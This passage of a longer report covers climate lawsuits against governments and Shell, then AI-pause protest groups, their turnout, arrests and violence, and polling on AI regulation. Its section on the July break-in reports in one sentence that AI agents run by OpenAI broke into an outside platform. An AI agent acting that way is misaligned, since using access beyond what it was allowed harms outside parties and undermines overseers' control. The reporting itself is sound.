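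The appeal judges also doubted that an order would reduce emissions. Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel that other firms had produced, and competitors would take over the sales. This displacement argument helped Shell, although it had failed for the Dutch government. The cases differ because a government can limit everyone's emissions on its territory, whereas an order against one seller does not restrict its competitors.

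Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) argues that Shell's duty to cut emissions must include a specific figure. Shell replied that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). A judgment is likely between April and September 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). Even if Milieudefensie wins then, Shell would have less than four years to reach a target that was nine years away in 2021.

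The appeal judges also gave campaigners a new argument by remarking that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty. Milieudefensie filed a second lawsuit about such projects in April 2026 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026).

Setzer and Higham wrote in June 2026 that no claimant had yet won a framework case against a company on both the law and the facts. On 25 June, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, according to Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026). The French claimants had an advantage over Milieudefensie because a 2017 law requires large French companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, so the judges did not have to derive the duty from general negligence law.

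### What the International Court of Justice added

In 2019 law students from the Pacific islands began a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Vanuatu's government adopted the idea, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court for its opinion. In July 2025 the judges answered unanimously that countries have a legal duty to make stringent emissions cuts, in line with science and fairness, and to regulate private companies. They also found that a country can break international law by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production. A country harmed by climate change can, the court held, hold one polluting country responsible even though many others contributed, if it can show a sufficiently direct link between the wrongful conduct and the damage.

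The opinion is not binding, but the General Assembly welcomed it in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8. China voted in favour, and the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against.

In January 2026 the district court in The Hague drew on the opinion and the Swiss women's case when it ordered the Dutch government to align its emission cuts with international standards and to adopt a plan to protect Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The government has appealed. Setzer and Higham caution that judges have so far cited the opinion mostly to reinforce conclusions they could reach under national or regional law.

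### How often claimants win, and what governments do next

Setzer and Higham counted 49 framework cases against governments that had reached a country's highest court, of which 18 (37 per cent) ended well for climate action. More than half of all 215 climate cases against governments at that level ended favourably, so narrower claims must win more often. These figures don't give the odds for a new claimant, because lawyers choose promising cases and sympathetic countries, many disputes never reach a top court, and the researchers had to judge which outcomes counted as good for the climate.

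Challenges to single projects are among the narrower claims. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the approvals of three offshore oil and gas fields because the government had not assessed the emissions from burning the fuel (Drugmand 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). In such cases, judges apply an environmental assessment law and only have to cancel a permit. The government can then do the assessment properly and approve the project again, but the delay can be enough to stop a project. After a similar British ruling in 2024, the developers of a coal mine in Cumbria gave up. In 2025, however, the US Supreme Court decided that an agency could approve an oil railway without considering the emissions from producing and refining the oil.

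Nobody has a reliable figure for how often governments comply. Major rulings led to new legislation in Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea. Germany reacted fastest. Within months of the Neubauer ruling, and shortly before an election, parliament raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55 to 65 per cent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 a later government loosened the law by dropping the binding yearly targets for individual sectors such as transport.

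Switzerland was more defiant. Two months after the Strasbourg ruling, both houses of its parliament declared that the country had already done enough. The committee of European governments that supervises such judgments did not accept this and kept the case open. The committee can apply diplomatic pressure but cannot set Switzerland's carbon budget itself.

The evidence of backlash is clearest in the United States. About 12 per cent of the climate cases filed worldwide in 2025 aimed to block or delay climate action, and 27 of those 31 cases were filed there. Many of them are reactions to climate policy, though, and would probably have been filed even if campaigners had never sued. Laws that shield companies from climate claims are better evidence of a reaction to litigation. A bill in the US Congress, the Stop the Climate Shakedowns Act, would end pending cases against companies. New Zealand's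 government has announced a similar law, and Bavaria has proposed one in Germany. Such laws can also block future claims.

Rulings can also help campaigners outside court. A review by Giuseppe Naglieri in Setzer and Higham's report cites research finding that people accept climate measures more readily when they hear that a court required the measures in order to protect rights. It also cites studies in which large fossil fuel producers' share prices fell after new lawsuits or court defeats. Investors evidently take such cases seriously, although a lower share price doesn't by itself reduce emissions.

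### What the winning claims relied on

The successful claimants could usually point to an agreed scientific target, a right the court was bound to protect, and a commitment the defendant had already made.

| Case | Agreed target | Right | Existing commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda | 25–40 per cent cut by 2020 | Life; private and family life | The government's earlier 30 per cent target | Won |
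| Neubauer | Limit on warming, with a carbon budget | Constitutional freedoms | Germany's own climate law | Won in part |
| KlimaSeniorinnen | 1.5°C limit | Private and family life | Swiss 2020 target, which the country missed | Won |
| Held | None needed | Clean and healthful environment | None needed | Won |
| Juliana | None that the court would enforce | A stable climate, which the US Constitution does not mention | None that the court would enforce | Lost |
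| Milieudefensie v. Shell | None for a single company | Life and private life, through negligence law | Shell's goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 | Won, then reversed; appeal pending |

Six famous cases are too few to establish a rule, and claimants can win without a target if they ask for little, as in Held. But the regional figures support the view that a written right helps claimants. Claimants in South and Southeast Asia win a high share of cases in the top courts, which Setzer and Higham attribute to environmental rights in those countries' constitutions. North American claimants win a smaller share, partly because of strict rules on standing.

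The government's existing commitment was the strongest answer to the charge that judges were making policy, because the Dutch court could say it was holding the government to a view the government itself had held until 2011. However, citing promises in court gives potential defendants a reason to make fewer of them. Some companies have responded to lawsuits over misleading green advertising by saying less about their climate plans, and a few have ended the plans.

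An agreed target takes the longest to obtain, and lawyers cannot produce one. The IPCC was 19 years old when it published the range of emissions cuts that Urgenda used, and governments took several more years to endorse it. If governments have endorsed no target for a newer danger, campaigners have a better chance with a modest request, like the one that succeeded in Montana, than with a demand for a national plan.

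## Street protests for an AI pause, 2023 to 2026

Most of the people who have protested against frontier AI since 2023 want developers to stop building more capable systems, a far larger demand than the Montana claimants made. Their movement is still small. About 300 people joined a February 2026 protest that its organisers called the largest ever to focus on AI.

### Five groups and their methods

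Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. He took the name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI held its first protest that May, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It wants a binding treaty that stops work on the most advanced general-purpose systems, and it forbids members to break the law. Between marches, volunteers write to legislators and ask to meet them. Two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it had spent under $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries and had enough money to last until October 2026. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

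Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024 after Elmore threw them out of an earlier group for wanting to break the law. Most of StopAI's members once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. They block office doors and accept arrest. They want more than a pause, and KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) quotes their call for a "permanent global ban" on superintelligence.

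Stop the AI Race, also in San Francisco, presses company heads to promise that they will pause if their rivals do. In London, Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in late 2025. They want citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question and vote on it, to have the legal power to decide how companies may develop AI.

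Irreplaceable is the newest of the five. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions launched it in August 2026 to win federal legislation, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). It is the only one whose founders could already call on large membership organisations.

### Irreplaceable's timetable for 2030

Irreplaceable has published a plan for each year until its deadline of 1 January 2030. In 2026 it recruits people who are already angry about AI. In 2027 it brings together unions, parents, teachers, nurses, faith leaders and campaign groups to agree on a federal agenda. In 2028, a presidential election year, it asks every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". In 2029 it presses the new president and Congress to pass a law within their first hundred days, and threatens members of Congress who refuse with hundreds of angry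 constituents at every public meeting.

The last step has the tightest schedule. The new president takes office on 20 January 2029, so the hundred days end around 30 April, eight months before the deadline. A law signed that day would exist by the deadline, but it might not yet apply to anyone. If it had the same 18-month delay as most of the SAFE AI Act, companies would not have to comply until late October 2030.

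Some protesters think even a law passed on schedule would come too late. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics studies on hold, said in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* in October 2026 that AI could wipe out humanity within two years. If she is right, that could happen before the president whom Irreplaceable hopes to persuade takes office.

### How many people came

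On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march through King's Cross, London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* also puts the peak at about 300, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. Both figures could be right, since people came and went. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen.

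StopAI joined a Stop the AI Race demonstration in San Francisco that March. Other demonstrators in the city objected the same month to OpenAI replacing Anthropic as the US military's main AI supplier, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

PauseAI responded to the September warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with a rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that about two dozen people gathered on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a large software conference in the city.

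Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October reached 50 US cities and college campuses. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of students left their classes at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, some worried about entry-level jobs and others about classmates who could no longer write an essay (News 12 Westchester, *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout*, 2026). If all 50 places drew as many people as OpenAI's office did, about 1,200 took part nationwide.

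| Protest | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen | Transformer's reporter |
| London, 28 February 2026 | More than 300 | PauseAI, an organiser |
| London, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at the peak | Transformer's reporter |
| London, 28 February 2026 | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug, an organiser |
| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | About two dozen | Torrez, a reporter |
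| OpenAI's office, 20 October 2026 | About two dozen | KQED's reporter |
| Purchase, New York, 20 October 2026 | Dozens | News 12 Westchester's reporter |

### From 300 marchers to a million

PauseAI UK has sketched a future in which a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. It says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, growing from the 300 people at the London march to a million would take nearly 12 doublings, or 82 months, which puts the Westminster march around December 2032. But PauseAI shared the London march with Pull the Plug. If only half of the 300 came for PauseAI, reaching a million would take one more doubling, until the middle of 2033.

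PauseAI UK doesn't expect steady growth to be enough. In its scenario, an AI disaster short of extinction frightens millions of people, and the group immediately announces a march and circulates a sign-up page.

One sympathetic critic replied that the trend would produce only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, by which time he thought AI might outperform top human experts. The other 990,000 would have to come because of the disaster. He put the chance of the doubling continuing at 50 per cent, of a suitable disaster at 10 per cent and of a government response at 10 per cent, for a combined chance of 0.5 per cent. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, objected that a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster than at other times, and put the chance of a disaster at about 30 per cent. If the government then had an even chance of responding, the combined chance would be 7.5 per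 cent. These numbers are guesses, and Miller warned against taking the seven-month doubling time literally. Both estimates depend far more on a disaster than on the growth rate.

### Extinction, jobs and electricity bills

People who fear extinction have allied with people who have more immediate complaints. Speakers on the London march talked about superintelligence, children's safety and corporate power. One illustrator had made a flag calling AI "the thief of everything". Many marchers brought up data centres and their water use. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners for its walkout, among them National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, a nonprofit that the AI researcher David Krueger founded to warn of AI's dangers.

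In an alliance, the people worried about extinction gain numbers. Miller estimated early in 2026 that PauseAI UK had about 100 volunteers who would turn up fairly reliably when asked, whereas a nurses' union has members, staff and branches. PauseAI UK also hopes that people who join over jobs will come to worry about extinction. Those who care most about jobs, children or bills gain the support of well-known scientists and can quote AI companies' own warnings. They also gain a reason for lawmakers to act quickly, which a complaint about electricity prices is less likely to provide.

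Their demands fit together less well. A pause on new models would leave today's chatbots on sale, so it would do little for a parent worried about a child using them, or for an illustrator whose work a company has already copied. Conversely, a company could pay for its own electricity and compensate every artist while it built superintelligence. Pull the Plug's assemblies might study the evidence and vote against a pause. Irreplaceable's slogan may also conflict with itself, because if "a stake" means a share of AI profits, people who receive one will have less reason to want a slowdown.

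The allies also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, warned in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm such an alliance. He cited data centres' water use as a topic on which the two sides have trouble agreeing. At the October walkout, a sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

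Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks the climate movement coped with similar variety because its members agreed on one goal, to limit warming. The London marchers had a rough equivalent. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told them they all wanted to "slow down". That shared goal is enough for a march, but the allies will have to choose between their priorities when a bill is negotiated. If Congress offered strict rules on children's chatbots in exchange for preempting state laws on frontier AI, a parents' group might reasonably accept while PauseAI refused.

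PauseAI US wants to keep both Republicans and Democrats on its side, and its organising director, Felix De Simone, says campaigners must avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change "at all costs". Irreplaceable's partners include the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, a group that opposes the immigration agency. Such partners can bring out experienced activists, but they make it harder to win over the sort of Reagan voters who once backed the nuclear freeze.

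### Quiet lobbying or public protest

Until about 2023, most people who worried about losing control of AI tried to persuade officials and companies in private. They had some success. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety information, Britain set up an institute to test models, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing requirements these advocates had championed. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Officials can easily abandon a policy that experts persuaded them to adopt if voters aren't paying attention.

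The main argument for protest is that it shows politicians how many people care. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference in Brussels at which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. They conclude that more briefings won't help such a politician unless her constituents also write to her. A poor turnout can therefore do harm, because a legislator who sees two dozen people outside OpenAI may decide that it is safe to ignore them.

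Opponents of mass protest fear that it will undermine lobbying. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would adopt crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and that lawmakers would associate serious researchers with people they regard as cranks. Rogers replies that many experts underestimate the public, though she takes the risk of political polarisation more seriously. PauseAI UK both protests and lobbies. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed the group's letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and an MP later proposed one of the group's amendments to a cybersecurity bill.

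Another dispute is over timing. Some of PauseAI's defenders accept that small protests achieve little alone. They think the group's value lies in being ready for an incident that suddenly makes the public care. Da Rui and Fournes likewise argue that the capacity to turn a sudden opportunity into policy has to exist before the opportunity comes. The defenders' best example is Germany, where the Fukushima accident led to mass protests and reactor closures, while countries without a strong anti-nuclear movement hardly reacted.

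A sceptic countered that large protests often start large. He had helped with campaigns against an internet copyright bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart, and did not remember a long series of small demonstrations before the big ones. He thought that media coverage draws the crowds, and that a group that stays small for many months will probably stay small. Others answered that the Stuttgart protesters drew on decades of environmental organising in the region. The nuclear freeze campaign offers some support for both views, because it went from a proposal to a million marchers in 26 months but relied on churches and unions that were much older.

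Events in September 2026 partly tested whether warnings could bring out a crowd. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, two company heads called for slower development, and PauseAI volunteers organised an emergency protest in Britain. Yet the San Francisco rallies in the following weeks drew only about two dozen people each. Either warnings alone are too weak to bring out a crowd, or the groups were too small to make use of them. PauseAI had earlier estimated that it would run out of money that October.

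### Blockades, hunger strikes and a jail sentence

On Saturday 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but the protesters refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The officers cited them and cut the chain. Unlike the farmers who stopped the machines at Wyhl, the protesters blocked an office at a weekend, which can hardly have delayed the company's work.

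Stop AI's members hoped to achieve more in court. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, was the first of them to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses an illegal act done to prevent a more serious harm, so the defence would need to present evidence about the danger of AI. A member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025, but the court quashed it the next month, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell did testify for Kaufmyn.

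The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts. The judge then dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on constitutional free-speech grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and told her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest, although officers had booked Reichstadter into the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

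The trial brought StopAI little attention, and only one news outlet came to the group's press conference on the opening day. Kaufmyn says the group is now turning from company executives to San Francisco's city supervisors because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". The supervisors are easier to meet than Altman, but a city cannot impose a worldwide ban.

In the autumn of 2025, Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him and call for an end to the technology's development. In London, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind. He had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore and thought pressing a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". Several news outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded,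 according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

By 2026 larger organisations had also taken up civil disobedience. On 10 August more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the occupation as part of a campaign in more than 20 states to make politicians "Dump Big Tech". Some students carried signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". The demand that politicians refuse the companies' money was easier to grant than a global ban, since a senator can do so without waiting for anyone else.

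### Violence and the groups' response

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Kirchner, StopAI's co-founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another StopAI leader, Matthew Hall, in a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He then disappeared, and no attack followed. StopAI says it removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025.

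On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. An hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. He had a manifesto warning that AI would cause humanity's "extinction", according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Police arrested two more people that Sunday after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether he was the target.

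PauseAI and StopAI condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had, however, posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", though PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. On StopAI's forum, he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after someone told him it would.

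Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of both groups, blames people who keep insisting that extinction is near, because their warnings can radicalise anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replies that groups seeking regulation are quite different from those that want to destroy technology. He adds that ignoring people's concerns can also push a few of them towards violence. Weiss-Blatt's worry is reasonable, but such warnings also come from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have all signed a statement that AI poses a severe risk to humanity.

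Rogers points out that a movement's most extreme members can draw attention to its cause or, especially if they are violent, discredit everyone in it. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect. PauseAI tries to protect itself by vetting its volunteers, controlling its public statements and refusing to work with groups it expects to encourage violence. But it also wants to recruit thousands of strangers quickly, and anyone can join its chat server.

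## What polls and experiments show about winning public support

PauseAI and its allies have never brought more than a few hundred people to a march, but most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. How many of them say they want a halt depends on the other answers the poll offers. Very few name AI as the issue they care about most.

### Support for a pause, a licence and a ban

In the summer of 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 US adults about a temporary pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 per cent favoured the pause and 16 per cent opposed it. Verasight presented the pause as a proposal from experts and mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead, which probably raised support.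 Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, got almost the same result in September 2026 when it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent backed pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence.

The best evidence on wording comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Respondents had to choose between pairs of policies. One option would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The institute calls this a ban, though most campaigners would call it a pause.

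| Limit on offer | Alternative | Chose the limit (per cent) | Chose the alternative (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar more powerful systems until proven safe | No regulation | 63 | 17 |
| Bar more powerful systems until proven safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21 | 66 |
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Formal review before release, as for new drugs | A light touch | 68 | 20 |
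| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65 | 22 |

Support for the halt fell by two-thirds when people could choose safety standards instead. Those standards included guardrails against people using AI to make bioweapons and against AI evading human control, so a voter could reasonably expect protection without giving up the technology. Many campaigners would reply that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that meets such standards. If they are right, strictly enforcing the standards would also stop development.

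Voters seem open to that. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, but that cannot explain the whole gap between 82 and 21 per cent. A campaign would probably do better to demand that companies prove control before proceeding, which is a form of licensing, than to demand a halt, even if the two would have much the same effect on the most advanced systems.

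The AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Pollsters with less interest in the outcome have found similar attitudes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. In a Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. They chose careful development even though the question mentioned competition with China, the companies' favourite argument.

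Britain has the most comparable figures outside the United States. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. Of these, 87 per cent supported making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier, Transformer reported. Finke notes that data from most other countries is sparse, so nobody knows whether a treaty would be popular in many of the countries that would have to sign it.

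### How much voters care

People can support a pause without considering it a priority. In May 2026, 1 per cent of likely voters in competitive congressional districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2 per cent called AI the country's biggest issue, compared with 29 per cent who named the cost of living. Including second choices raised AI's share to only 4 per cent.

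Other questions make AI look far more important. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 35 per cent named AI among the most important issues in their vote. In November's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026).

| Poll in 2026 | What people could answer | Share (per cent) |
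|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | AI is the top priority for Congress | 1 |
| Puck, July | AI is the country's biggest issue | 2 |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3 |
| Gallup, October | Data-centre construction is extremely important to my vote | 30 |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is among the most important issues in my vote | 35 |
| NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56 |

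Most of the difference comes from the form of the question. People who have to pick a single issue pick the one that hurts them most, which in 2026 was usually the cost of living, but when they can call any number of issues important, they can include AI without leaving out another. In the AP-NORC poll, 85 per cent also named the economy and 64 per cent the war with Iran.

The exit poll is also weak evidence of opinion on frontier AI, because Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe the poll's subject as "AI data centers". A voter worried about her electricity bill could call that a major factor without having an opinion on superintelligence. Campaigners who quote the 56 per cent as a mandate for a pause may be counting voters who have never considered one.

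Calling an issue a major factor also does not mean that it changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built near them but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, much as many supporters of the nuclear freeze voted for Reagan in 1984. Knox (2026) reported in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that the economy was the leading concern in the exit poll.

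Reason, a libertarian magazine, supports data centres but argues that sceptics have misread the 3 per cent of people who named them in October. Hardly anyone would have done so two years earlier, it says, and anger about data centres feeds a broader anger about prices. This is probably right, and it explains why groups such as Irreplaceable begin with electricity bills.

### The July break-in and the September warnings

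Campaigners have long expected an incident or a warning from inside the industry to change public opinion. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into an outside platform, which was much closer to what campaigners feared than a chatbot giving a wrong answer. In September, the companies' own staff gave warnings. On the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on testing AI for hidden dangers, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to a page of quotations compiled by Irreplaceable. Two days later, Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone. Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September.

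People have some reason to believe an employee who criticises the company that pays him. A company head's warnings are harder to judge, because saying that his product is immensely powerful also advertises it.

As far as separate polls can show, the share of people who said AI was moving too fast did not rise much after these events, which suggests that the events did not transform public opinion.

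| Poll in 2026 | Too fast (per cent) | About right (per cent) | Too slow (per cent) | Not sure (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57 | 26 | 2 | 15 |
| AP-NORC, September | 64 | 27 | 8 | Not reported |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the March ones from a survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), and the last from Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The first two polls differ by six points, although they were taken only a few weeks apart and nothing comparable to the September warnings happened in between. A one-point rise by September is therefore not evidence that worry grew. A YouGov poll in May found 71 per cent saying "too fast", according to TechRadar's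 *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, so anyone comparing only that poll with September's would conclude that worry had fallen.

Comparing polls by the same firm is safer, and these show some sign of a change. YouGov polled Americans for The Economist on 18–21 September, within two weeks of Coxon's resignation, and its report, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), described concerns as "rising quickly". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that, in a poll the following week, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The warnings may have made people who already wanted a slower pace more worried. It is hardly possible to separate their effect from that of the July break-in, because most of the polls date from the spring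 or the autumn.

Local annoyances have changed public opinion more than broader concerns about AI have. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, which compares two national surveys, finds that opposition to a nearby data centre had risen by 12 points since March, while expectations of AI and views on regulating it had barely changed.

The September warnings did affect politicians quickly. Senator Chris Murphy recommended one of them to his followers on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. He could act faster than the public because he only had to make up his own mind, and he already knew from polls that most voters wanted more caution.

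### Extinction, jobs, children and corporate power

Campaigners disagree about whether talk of human extinction attracts supporters or puts them off. A related worry is that it distracts people from AI's present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, others read about present harms such as biased decisions, and others read about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

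This is encouraging for alliances like the one behind the October walkout, because a speaker on extinction does not seem to draw attention from a speaker on jobs. Organisers still can't tell from this result which speaker would persuade a listener to join, write to a legislator or change her vote. Reading a headline before a survey is also a much weaker experience than hearing the same message from friends for a year.

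Ordinary polls suggest which subjects have a receptive audience. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI would do more good or harm in 13 areas, and expected benefit exceeded expected harm only in medical research, by 41 points. Expected harm led by 63 points for privacy and data security, 50 for children's safety online and 46 for jobs. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 registered voters, who were most concerned about immediate risks to themselves and their families. Parents and workers therefore need less persuading that there is a problem, though a law on chatbots or retraining might be enough to satisfy them.

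A middle course is to warn about people misusing AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Misuse is easier to picture, and it is a reason to restrict powerful models before release. But people who fear loss of control also want to stop companies from building such models even if they are never released, and misuse is a weaker reason for that.

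The appeal of a message also depends on what it asks for. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the claim that more data centres would bring jobs and help America compete with China. The reply that called for protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share had a net rating of +44, while the one that called for slowing or stopping construction scored 40 points lower. Navigator's messages were about data centres, but the AI Policy Institute found the same preference for conditions over prohibition when it asked about AI models. An attack on corporate power seems to work best when it demands that companies pay or obey rules.

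Opponents of limits also have an audience. In the Blue Rose Research survey, 44 per cent of people were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 per cent were pessimistic, although most thought it was moving too fast. A campaign that describes AI as worthless may lose people who expect it to help find cures for diseases but want it developed more carefully.

### Whether AI limits are becoming a party issue

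Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on the broadest questions. The AI Policy Institute found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The gap on mandatory standards was also five points. Age divided people more. Among voters under 35, 41 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Irreplaceable's campus walkouts were therefore recruiting from the least worried part of the electorate, while older people, who vote more reliably, mostly did not take part.

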